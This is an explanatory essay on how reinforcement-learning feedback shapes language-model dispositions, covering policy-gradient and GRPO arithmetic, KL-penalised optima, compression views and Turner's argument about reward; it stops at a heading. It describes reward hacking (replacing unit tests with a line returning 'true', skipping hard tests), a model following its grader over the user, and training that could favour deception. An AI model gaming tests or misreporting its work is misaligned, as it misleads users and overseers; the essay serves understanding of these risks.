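# How learned behavioural rules relate to the training signal that produced them

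## How training feedback changes a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. A program builds a reply by repeatedly drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. Researchers call the mapping from a situation to the probability of each possible output the model's policy.

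Developers train a model with a limited set of example answers, preferences and scores, which together make up the training signal. Yet the finished model behaves in fairly regular ways even in situations that nobody scored. A stable tendency of this sort is called a disposition. A behavioural rule is a general description that predicts a disposition, such as "asks before deleting files". The description can be accurate even if nothing inside the network resembles it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how such rules relate to the signal that produced them. Much of the disagreement is about how a piece of feedback changes the model's parameters.

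### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the time. The network processes an enormous body of text, and each step changes its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in the main phase, then on smaller, more selective datasets rich in mathematics, code and long documents.

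Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by training Llama 3.1 further, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

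Further training normally begins with fine-tuning on example answers. Developers collect prompts with good replies, and the model continues to predict the next token as before, but only on this material. Every token of the reply is a target, while the prompt does not count towards the error, so the model learns to produce replies rather than predict users' questions.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from replies it writes itself rather than from target text. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, gives each reply a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards derive from people's preferences. Later work followed the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, asked people to compare outputs, trained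 a reward model to predict their choices, and then optimised the language model against the reward model's scores. According to Lambert, this used about 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts with comparisons and 31,000 prompts for the last step. The usual formula for training a reward model predicts people's preferences from the difference between two replies' scores. The predicted probability that a person prefers reply i to reply j is 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores. A one-point lead therefore gives a probability of about 73 per cent, and adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

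When a result is easy to check, developers can train without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one, and code by running unit tests, which check that the code gives the right outputs for given inputs. The reward is commonly 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. Ettinger and colleagues trained first on example answers, then with a preference method that raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model, and finally with verifiable rewards.

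These later stages are much shorter than pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family, pretraining took about 47 days and everything after it about 9. Lambert estimates that DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made verifiable rewards popular, used only about 5 per cent of its total computation after pretraining, and he notes that the share has grown since. Feedback therefore acts on a policy that can already produce a very wide range of replies. Lambert uses the term "elicitation theory" for the view that the later stages mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. He expects it to hold for light training recipes but not for the heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models. Even in heavy reinforcement learning, though, a reward can only act on replies that the model happens to produce.

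### One update, worked through

Suppose a model with parameters θ gives reply y to prompt x and earns reward r. Let b be a baseline, roughly the reward one would expect on that prompt. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, changes the parameters by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here πθ(y | x) is the probability of the reply under the policy and α is a small positive step size. The gradient, ∇θ log πθ(y | x), has one entry for each parameter and points in the direction that raises the log-probability of the reply fastest. The difference r − b is called the advantage. When it is positive, the step follows the gradient and the reply becomes more likely; when it is negative, the step goes the opposite way. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes its own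 term to the gradient.

The baseline reduces noise in the updates. The gradients of the log-probability average to zero over all the replies a policy could give, because the probabilities must sum to one, so subtracting a constant from the reward does not change the average update. It does change the update from a single small batch. With rewards of 0 and 1, for example, a failed reply contributes nothing without a baseline, but subtracting a positive baseline gives it a negative weight, so the update makes that reply less likely.

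Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced, takes several replies to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Take four replies with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is ½, and the advantages are +½, −½, −½ and +½. With g₁ to g₄ for the gradients of the four log-probabilities, the averaged update is

Δθ = (α/4)(½g₁ − ½g₂ − ½g₃ + ½g₄) = (α/8)(g₁ + g₄ − g₂ − g₃)

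The update makes the first and fourth replies more likely and the other two less likely. Variants of the method change the size of the step but not its direction. Using the average reward of the other three replies as the baseline gives advantages of +⅔ and −⅔. The standard form of GRPO subtracts the average of all four rewards and divides by their standard deviation (here ½), which gives +1 and −1. Many recipes add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting behaviour.

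Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the general case for rewards of 0 and 1. If k of R replies succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 − k/R and each failure has an advantage of −k/R. If one of four replies succeeds, it gets +¾ and each failure gets −¼. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

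The formula does not single out the part of the reply that earned the reward. Mishra and colleagues prove that when the only reward comes at the end, every token in a reply receives the same advantage, including "irrelevant preamble and filler". Suppose that the first and fourth replies above both open with "Certainly! Let's take this step by step", while the two failures go straight to the code. The opening follows the same prompt in both replies, so its gradient is the same and the weights add up to ½ + ½ = 1, which makes the opening more likely. If the first and second replies had shared it instead, the sum would have been ½ − ½ = 0. Over many prompts, the updates to a stylistic feature unrelated to success therefore tend to cancel, apart from some random variation. A feature that regularly accompanies success becomes more common, whether or not it contributed.

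Uniform credit also causes problems for agents that work through many steps. *DRACO* (2026) describes how a single number weights every decision in a long run equally, from the first to the last. In agents that call tools, according to *TACO* (2026), uniform credit reinforces useless code whenever the run ends correctly and penalises a correct early step whenever a later tool call spoils the answer. Both papers propose assigning credit more finely. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, already does this to some extent by using a second network to estimate the expected reward at each token. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't require uniform credit, although some widely used methods rely on it.

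Mishra and colleagues suggest that training feedback favours the learning of whole templates. When they trained a small Nvidia model on mathematics problems, its gradients lay along only about two directions, whether a group held two, four or eight replies. The result for eight replies is the strongest evidence, because two replies cannot produce more than two directions anyway. The link between so few directions and the learning of templates is a conjecture that they did not test.

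Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models brought goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch, and that the optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of responses, accounted for 66.7 per cent of the mentions. OpenAI found that a reward signal for that personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that it removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Unlike in the case of the cheerful opening, the grader itself scored the wording higher, so training favoured it systematically, although nobody had intended this.

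Each training step changes parameters that the model also uses to reply to every other prompt. A change that makes four replies on one task more or less likely will therefore also shift the probabilities of replies on tasks that nobody has graded. This is often useful. Lambert notes that gains on the training questions carry over to new questions and to some domains that were not in the training data. But the formula determines only the direction of the step, and nobody can tell from it in advance where else the model's behaviour will change, or how.

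### Wants, scores and behaviour

People can mean four different things by what training "taught" a model. They can mean what the designers want, such as code that does what the user needs, or what the grader scores, such as whether twelve tests pass. They can also mean what the model does in training, while its replies are being graded, or what it does elsewhere, including in situations unlike those that training covered (out of distribution). A claim about one of these does not automatically apply to the others.

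A flawed grader can give high scores to behaviour its designers don't want. The blog post *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a reward for passing unit tests, which a program can earn by replacing the tests with a line that always returns "true". Earning reward in an unintended way is called reward hacking. A flaw in the grader does not guarantee that the model will exploit it, because if no sampled reply ever tampers with the tests, no update can strengthen tampering. The model's behaviour in training may be better than what the grader rewards, or much worse if the model keeps failing.

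A model can behave differently outside training even when the grader made no mistakes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a model in new situations competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. *Reward Function Design* limits the term to systems with a learned value function, which is an internal estimate of future reward. GRPO, a method for training language models, doesn't use a learned value function, so the broader definition suits these models better.

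### A coding assistant and four rules

Suppose a coding assistant is trained on programming tasks, each with its own tests. It earns 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise. If the tests are sound, so that code passes exactly when it does the task as specified, at least four rules describe a model that earns full reward: do the task as specified; make the tests pass; do what the grader seems to want; act as a conscientious engineer would.

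All four lead to replies that pass, so they get the same reward. The update strengthens whatever computation made the passing reply likely, and quite different computations could have made it likely.

The rules are nevertheless different in kind. Passing tests is a proxy, a feature that correlated with reward but was not what the designers wanted. Doing what the grader seems to want is reward-seeking, which Højmark and colleagues define as representing one's grader and basing behaviour on what one believes it rewards. They distinguish this from reward hacking. A model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" is hacking its reward, but it may do so from a narrow habit, without representing a grader at all. The engineer is a persona, a character with traits and habits that a language model can simulate, and its traits extend well beyond programming.

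These rules can lead to different behaviour when there are no tests, for example when a user asks for a script to rename a folder of photographs. A model that does the task as asked writes the script with its usual care. A model that learned only to pass tests has none to pass, so its script may be good or careless. A reward-seeker's behaviour depends on whether it believes that anyone is grading, and Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could misgeneralise where grading is absent or no longer influences it. A model that acts like a conscientious engineer might first try the script on a copy of the folder.

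The conflict is sharper when the tests are wrong. Suppose the task is to round prices to the nearest penny, but one test expects them to be rounded down. Code that does what was asked fails that test, so a model following the rule about passing tests would round down. The engineer would round to the nearest penny and report that the test contradicts the request. A reward-seeker would round down if it took the tests to be its grader, but might not if it expected a person to read the code. Højmark and colleagues give a real example of a model following the grader instead of the user. Late in training, the model was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

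If some tests used in training are wrong, the four rules no longer receive the same reward. If three of four replies round correctly and fail, while the fourth rounds down and passes, the advantages are −¼ for each correct reply and +¾ for the wrong one. A small share of wrong tests can therefore steadily train the model against doing the task as asked, and each wrong reply is reinforced most strongly while such replies are still rare.

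In the last situation, which doesn't involve code, a user asks for comments on a business plan with an error in its sales figures. Doing the task as asked means giving comments, but doesn't determine what they say, and the rule about tests doesn't predict the response at all. A reward-seeker would praise the plan if it believed that graders like praise. The engineer would point out the error, assuming the character's honesty carries over. The programming scores didn't measure behaviour in this case, but they changed the parameters that will produce the answer.

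The example raises three questions. The first is whether rules like these summarise the feedback, so that a short description of many thousands of scores also describes the model well. The second is how the rules extend beyond the feedback. Four rules fit the same scores, so something other than the scores has to determine which of them the model follows when a user brings photographs or a business plan. The third is how a rule can diverge from the signal that produced it, so that the grader, or the designers behind it, would now score the behaviour differently.

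## The view that a learned rule summarises its feedback

On one view, a disposition is a compressed record of the grades that produced it. A coding assistant's changed tendencies reflect what its thousands of passes and failures had in common, without keeping each result, much as a line fitted to scattered points shows their trend. The mathematics of training with a KL penalty gives this view its most exact support.

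### What penalised training aims at

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximises, for each prompt x,

E[r(x, y)] − β Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The first term is the average reward of replies y drawn from π. The sum runs over all possible replies and gives the divergence of π from the starting model, π₀. The positive number β sets the price of moving away from that model, and the logarithm is the natural one. The best policy under this objective is

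π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new policy π* gives each reply a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β). Dividing by Z(x), the total of these products over all replies, makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats this proof for whole runs of an agent.

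Suppose the starting model gives one reply with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the grader scores the common reply 0 and the rare one 1. At β = 0.5, the rare reply's probability is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.39, which gives 0.739, while the common reply's figure stays at 0.9. Dividing each by their sum gives the rare reply a probability of about 0.45. At β = 0.25, the factor is e⁴ ≈ 54.6, and the rare reply's probability rises to about 0.86.

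In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the weight of the evidence for it, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The starting model is the prior, and exp(reward / β) is the weight of the evidence. In the example, the odds of the rewarded reply start at 1 to 9, and the reward multiplies them by e² or e⁴.

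At the optimum, two replies with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had before training. If the starting model wrote tidy programs three times as often as untidy ones, and both kinds pass, the optimal policy does the same. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never curse. Their target distribution gives cursing replies a probability of zero and scales up all the others equally, so the system otherwise talks as it did before. The optimal policy is therefore the starting model, changed only by the distinctions the grader made.

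Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring replies. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it would happen even with a perfect reward. When replies are graded pass or fail and β is very small, failing replies almost vanish while passing replies keep their original proportions relative to each other, so the policy is close to the starting model conditioned on passing. With no penalty, every mixture of passing replies is equally good, including one that repeats a single program, so the objective no longer determines which mixture the model ends up with.

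Real training only approaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) states that the Bayesian equivalence holds as training converges, and adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Korbak and colleagues also concede that the network may be unable to produce the target distribution under any setting of its parameters.

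### Reading the reward back

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues built a training method on this equation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The equation's last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so β times the log-ratio of new to old probability gives the reward up to a constant for each prompt. In the example with β = 0.5, the rewarded reply gives 0.5 × log(0.451 / 0.1) ≈ 0.75 and the other gives 0.5 × log(0.549 / 0.9) ≈ −0.25. These values differ by 1, and adding the constant, 0.5 × log 1.639 ≈ 0.25, restores the original rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 0.25 the two values are about 0.54 and −0.46, which also differ by 1.

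The usual model of human comparisons depends only on the difference between two replies' scores, so the unknown constant for each prompt cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore fit a policy's log-ratios directly to people's choices, just as older methods fit the scores of a separate reward model. They prove that, under mild assumptions, these log-ratios can represent every reward function consistent with the comparison model, apart from that constant.

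This makes the idea of a record literal, but the equation returns a reward for any two models. If someone added random noise to a model's parameters, β times the log-ratio of the damaged model to the original would define a reward for which the damaged model is optimal. Extracting a reward from a model is therefore not enough to show that training stored one there. The extracted reward also has to agree with the grades.

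The formula also does not determine how the policy should behave on prompts that training did not cover. It gives the optimum for each prompt separately, so grades on a programming task do not affect the optimum for comments on a business plan. If the policy were a table with one row per prompt, training would leave the rows for ungraded prompts unchanged. In a network with shared parameters, training does change the replies to the business plan, and the log-ratio then implies a reward for them that no grader gave. Rafailov and colleagues leave open how such implicit rewards generalise.

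### When a rule is shorter than its evidence

A record of feedback can carry over to new prompts only if it takes the form of a rule. Description length, an idea Jorma Rissanen developed in 1978, is one way to judge whether a rule is a good summary. The fewer bits it takes in total to state the rule and list its exceptions, the better the summary.

Suppose 1,000 judgements each mark a known reply as acceptable or unacceptable, with both verdicts equally common. Listing the verdicts takes 1,000 bits. If a rule gets a fraction p of them wrong, listing its exceptions takes about H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per judgement. H(0.1) is about 0.469 and H(0.15) about 0.610. The totals below are for invented rules of 20 and 60 bits.

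| Description | 100 judgements | 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| List of every verdict | 100 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 20-bit rule, right on 85% | 81 bits | 630 bits |
| 60-bit rule, right on 90% | 107 bits | 529 bits |

For 100 judgements, the cruder rule is the better summary. The more accurate rule takes more bits than simply listing the judgements, so it compresses nothing. Its greater accuracy offsets its extra 40 bits only after about 284 judgements. On this account, more feedback supports more detailed rules, and a model with little feedback should do better with crude ones.

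The same arithmetic applies to the coding assistant. When the tests are sound, "do the task as specified" and "make the tests pass" both predict every grade, so the shorter rule is the better summary. Suppose instead that wrong tests reverse 20 grades in 1,000. The rule about tests still predicts every grade, but the rule about the task needs about 141 extra bits to record its exceptions. The rule about tests is then the better summary, even though it reproduces the errors, unless it takes over 141 bits more to state. At the same error rate, the saving on exceptions grows in proportion to the number of grades.

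The length of a rule depends on the language it is stated in. "Act as a conscientious engineer would" is short in English because English speakers already know what engineers do, but it would be very long in a language without those concepts. For a fine-tuned model, it is natural to measure a rule's length by the number of bits needed to turn the starting model into the new one. By this measure, a rule can be very short if it draws on what the starting model already contains.

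### How much information the grades contain

A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, so 100,000 grades carry at most 100,000 bits, which is 12.5 kilobytes, or roughly 2,000 words of plain text. The total is lower if passes and failures are not equally common. If 90 per cent of replies pass, each grade carries about 0.47 bits, and if every reply fails, the grades carry none.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues for this limit from the policy-gradient update, which multiplies a gradient by an advantage. The gradient depends only on the model and the reply, which both exist before the grader gives a score, so only the advantage can carry new information about what the grader rewards. If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits per reply, regardless of the reply's length or the model's size.

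Pretraining supplies far more information than the grades do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* roughly estimates that GPT-4 stores about 3 bits per token of training text, assuming a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens. At that rate, 100,000 grades hold about as much information as 33,000 tokens of text. A disposition to work like a careful engineer involves knowing what a backup is, which mistakes are serious and when a client would want to be asked. Very little of this knowledge could fit into the grades, so most of it must come from elsewhere, chiefly pretraining.

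The limit applies to policy-gradient methods with one score at the end of each reply. Scores for individual steps can carry more information, and so can example answers, which Thinking Machines estimates at around one bit per token. Methods that train a model to predict its surroundings might also extract more from each attempt. A reward model's finely graded score can carry more than one bit, but no more than 16 if it is stored as a 16-bit number. The limit counts only information about the grader. The developers' choice of prompts is also informative, and the model's own sampled replies affect the parameters whatever the grader rewards.

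A few bits can still change behaviour a great deal, because one bit is enough to choose between two elaborate ways of working if the model is already capable of both. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues, admittedly speculatively, that reinforcement learning succeeds because its few bits all concern success at the task, while most of what pretraining teaches about a text is irrelevant to the task. By this argument, reinforcement learning works only when the target behaviour is a few bits away from the starting model, and it could not teach a language from scratch. The post assumes that the reward is correct. If the test is wrong, the bit is just as informative about the grader but misleading about the task.

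### Very small updates

If feedback contains little information, a small change to the model should be able to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two much thinner matrices. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1, the smallest version, performed as well as training the whole network. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 replies each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of feedback. The rank-1 addition to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had about 3 million parameters, which is far more capacity than that feedback could fill.

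In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train only 13 new ones. Fixed random matrices converted these into changes across the model's layers. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95 per cent. Training made three passes through 7,500 problems with four replies to each, so the 208-bit update was learned from 90,000 grades.

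Fine-tuning on example answers did much worse at these sizes, reaching 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that an example answer doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so the model has to learn irrelevant details that would tend to cancel out in reinforcement learning.

The model may not have learned much mathematics from its 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues propose that it already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance towards longer answers. Their own results give this some support. In a second set of experiments, the same model scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before training, a figure from another group's evaluation, and 91.8 per cent with 13 trained parameters. The apparent gain therefore depends a good deal on how one prompts and scores the model. The gain was clearer on the average of six mathematics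 benchmarks, which rose from 40.3 per cent before training to 50.1 with 13 parameters and 55.2 with the whole network trained. Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to perform as well, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. All the tests were mathematical, so they don't show that 26 bytes could hold a disposition such as honesty.

A short update also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove that, with high probability, a model's average reward on new prompts is no lower than its average on the training prompts minus a penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is

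(1 + 1/√n) √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

C is the size of the compressed update in bits, m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of replies sampled for each prompt, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 500,000 prompts, 64 replies each and δ = 0.05, a one-kilobyte update (8,000 bits) has a penalty of about 0.08. A one-megabyte update has a penalty of about 2.6, which makes the guarantee useless because the reward can't exceed 1.

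The guarantee expresses the intuition that a short rule can't have memorised half a million answers. Zhu and colleagues applied it to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The accuracy they could guarantee was 9 to 51 per cent above the starting model's and within 6 to 11 per cent of the trained model's. The guarantee covers only new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. For prompts from another source, they need fresh labelled examples, and the formula no longer includes the size of the update. A short rule learned from programming tasks therefore has no guarantee when a user asks for help with a business plan.

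### Systems that compress feedback on purpose

Some researchers have built the compression step into the learning process. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024) alternate between training an agent on reward and having a language model write a rule for scoring well. The model bases the rule on a comparison of the agent's highest- and lowest-scoring attempts. In the next round of training, the agent keeps learning from reward but also leans towards the actions the rule recommends.

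In one task, agents navigated seven-by-seven mazes. Red marked some squares where the best move was south, and blue marked some where it was north and then east. The agents' final rules included the meaning of red in every trial and the meaning of blue in 60 per cent of them. Agents with rules learned faster than agents without them on a new maze with the same colour code but a different route. When the researchers changed the code so that red meant west, all the final rules included the new meaning. In a study with 50 students, those who received a rule from a similar maze needed fewer steps than those who saw a map of that maze's best moves or had no help.

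The final rules summarised the reward pattern correctly, but they weren't enough to reproduce the agents' behaviour. When Srivastava and colleagues let the language model choose moves from these rules alone, it solved none of the mazes in the time allowed. The rules gave no directions for uncoloured squares, and the language model was bad at planning, so the result doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

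Another task shows how much the summariser can add. One agent used numbers to tell a second agent which balls to pick, and any consistent code could earn full reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning settled on arbitrary codes. Agents with the bottleneck converged on the code people prefer, in which "1" means ball 1. The preference came from the language model, not the reward. The language model still responded to the feedback, however. When the first agent used a fixed, scrambled code, learners that wrote their own rules adapted faster than learners with a fixed instruction to match the numbers.

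Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024), in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, express strategies as small computer programs and search for ones that are both simple and effective. Their score for a strategy π is

log p(π | optimal) = βV(π) + log p(π) + constant

V(π) is the average reward the strategy earns, and p(π) is a prior probability that is higher for shorter programs. The equation has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum, but with a prior over programs instead of replies. Here β multiplies the reward, so a large β favours effective strategies and a small β favours simple ones.

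Correa and colleagues tried the method on a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds, played 20 times. One of the simplest strategies was to stay with a machine after a win and switch after a loss. A longer program kept a running tally of wins and losses for each machine and did much better. Most of the more effective programs were small variations on that tally. The search also found a strategy between these two, which counted wins, ignored losses and chose with some randomness. It did slightly better than switching after every loss, and it resembles a bias towards learning from rewards that experimenters have observed in rodents and people.

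These programs are summaries by construction, since the prior favours short programs. What counts as short also depends on the operations available. The search produced a version of the stay-or-switch strategy that used an indexing trick instead of an ordinary "if" statement, because the trick was more probable under the prior. A person would probably find the "if" statement simpler.

### Reward as evidence

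In the compression accounts, the rule summarises the grades. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a paper on motivation in humans and other animals, de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about what he calls basic value. Standard theory treats reward as both the signal that drives learning and the thing the agent tries to obtain, but he separates the two. In his account, a reward signal updates the mind's estimate of basic value, and the mind aims at basic value itself. He compares this with sight, where signals from the retina update our estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object and not the retina.

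The two accounts have different implications for the faulty test for rounding prices. The shortest summary of the grades includes the test's mistake, whereas an agent that treated grades as evidence could discount the test once it understood that the test was faulty, much as a person discounts an optical illusion. For the same reason, de Font-Reaulx argues, a rational agent of this kind would not seize control of its own reward signal, since doing so would only create misleading evidence.

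He also states when ordinary learning from reward would arrive at the right values. In a simple setting where the agent keeps a separate estimate for each situation, the signal only has to be correct on average in each one. Random grading errors then average out, but systematic ones do not. In his example, an agent's basic value is healthy eating but its signal is sugar, so its estimates never converge on the truth. The account sets a standard for treating reward as evidence but gives no reason to think that language models meet it. A policy-gradient update uses the score in the same way whether or not the model represents anything the score is evidence of.

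### Whether training finds the short rule

The main objection to the summary view is that none of this shows that gradient descent finds the shortest rule that fits the feedback. The KL penalty depends on how much the probabilities of a model's replies change, not on how many bits it would take to describe the change. A long list of special cases and a simple principle receive the same penalty if they produce the same replies on the training prompts. Correa and colleagues got short programs because they used a prior that favoured them, and Srivastava and colleagues got sentences because they asked a language model to write them. Neural networks may have their own bias towards simple functions, but that is a separate empirical claim.

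The guarantee from Zhu and colleagues doesn't fill the gap, because it holds for any short update, no matter how someone found it. Finding one took considerable engineering. They trained a larger update with ordinary reinforcement learning, trained a tiny one to imitate it token by token, and then rounded the tiny update's numbers to a few levels. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that training the tiny update directly by reinforcement learning lowered the guaranteed accuracy by about 15 per cent on average. With an ordinary rank-1 update, the guarantee became useless.

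The tiny updates kept 84 to 97 per cent of the larger ones' performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. A short rule can therefore do nearly the same job, but the larger model may not have been using it. It could have performed well through thousands of separate learned behaviours that a rule of a few kilobytes can approximate.

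## The dispute over whether reinforcement builds habits or a pursuit of reward

Some researchers expect most trained agents to score well through thousands of separate behaviours, each of which reward has strengthened in the situations where it helped. In a coding model, these behaviours would together produce code that passes its tests, without the model needing a general rule. Others expect long training to produce one general strategy of working out what earns reward and then doing it. Agents of both kinds could have identical scores in training, but they would behave differently when completing the task and earning the reward require different actions.

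### Turner's two claims

The best-known argument that reinforcement builds habits is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that earn a lot of reward and would also reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward internally. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and Proximal Policy Optimization, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and don't plan with an explicit model of the environment.

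Turner claims in the essay that trained agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also describes reward as a reinforcement schedule, which makes certain actions more likely in certain situations and so gradually shapes how the agent thinks. Practitioners usually treat reward instead as a kind of utility function, a statement of how good each outcome is.

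The update rule is good evidence for the claim about training. In a GRPO group of four replies, a reward of 1 changes nothing if every reply passes, but gives an advantage of ¾ if only one does. The effect of a score therefore depends on how well the model was already doing, which would be strange if the score simply measured the reply's quality. But part of the disagreement is about words. In a comment on the essay, Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the earlier paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, agrees about the mechanism but sees no harm in calling reward an objective function. With a KL penalty, reward does determine which policy training aims at, but this doesn't establish whether that policy pursues reward.

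To support the claim about what agents value, Turner imagines a person who trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. While the agent works, its network mostly processes information about trash, cans and its own movements. Each press strengthens tendencies such as grabbing an object when the trash detector responds near the centre of the visual field. Suppose the agent later learns that the button changes its network. Pressing the button would make the agent more likely to press it again, but none of its acquired tendencies favours that result. An agent that steers towards tidy rooms would even have a reason not to press the button, since it could predict that doing so would turn it into an agent that no longer tidies.

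Turner argues that training doesn't favour thoughts about reward over any others that precede success. A young agent might think "putting trash away leads to reward", and training would then strengthen this thought. But if the room happened to be blue, the agent could equally think "putting trash away leads to the wall being blue", and training would strengthen that too. This argument is good for an agent that starts with no concept of reward, but much weaker for a language model, which has encountered many descriptions of reinforcement learning in pretraining and may well produce thoughts about graders from the start. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case.

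He also corrected the essay's original claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In an edit later that year, he conceded that this isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. The change that most increases a reply's probability doesn't have to strengthen the computation that produced it. A habit can therefore develop from computations that had little to do with the first successes.

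### Whether a model receives its reward

People often explain reinforcement learning by comparing it to dog training. The owner gives the dog a biscuit when it sits, and the dog learns to sit because it likes biscuits. The blog post *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that this comparison is wrong because the model never receives the reward. After an episode ends, a separate program computes the reward and adjusts the model's parameters, so the next episode begins with a slightly different network. The post instead compares training to selective breeding, in which a trainer asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds those that do and kills the rest. After enough generations, the dogs sit on command even though none of them was ever given a biscuit.

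*Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes two ways training could lead to deception, neither of which requires the model to want reward. They replace the common argument that models will learn to mislead because they want reward and people sometimes reward misleading answers. First, when people approve of misleading answers, they make such answers more likely, whether or not the model wants anything. Second, training might select a model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with approval, and that model could deceive people to achieve it. The second danger arises only if training has first made the model goal-directed.

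The post goes too far, though, in treating it as obvious that a model can't learn the goal of getting more reward, on the grounds that it never sees the reward. A coding agent commonly runs the tests while it works and can learn a good deal about its coming score from the results. Developers could also include the score in the model's input. Even without this information, a model can act on a belief about what its grader rewards, just as a student can write for an examiner whose marks arrive months later.

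The breeding comparison is also limited because breeders choose among dogs that vary by chance, whereas gradient descent calculates a change to one network. A reader commenting on the same post warns against thinking only about selection, as if training simply picked a model with low error from all possible models. Training reaches its result through many small changes, so the starting model and the path both matter. Turner's case depends on this too, because the trash-collecting agent avoids the button only if its interest in trash develops first.

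### Many drives with different triggers

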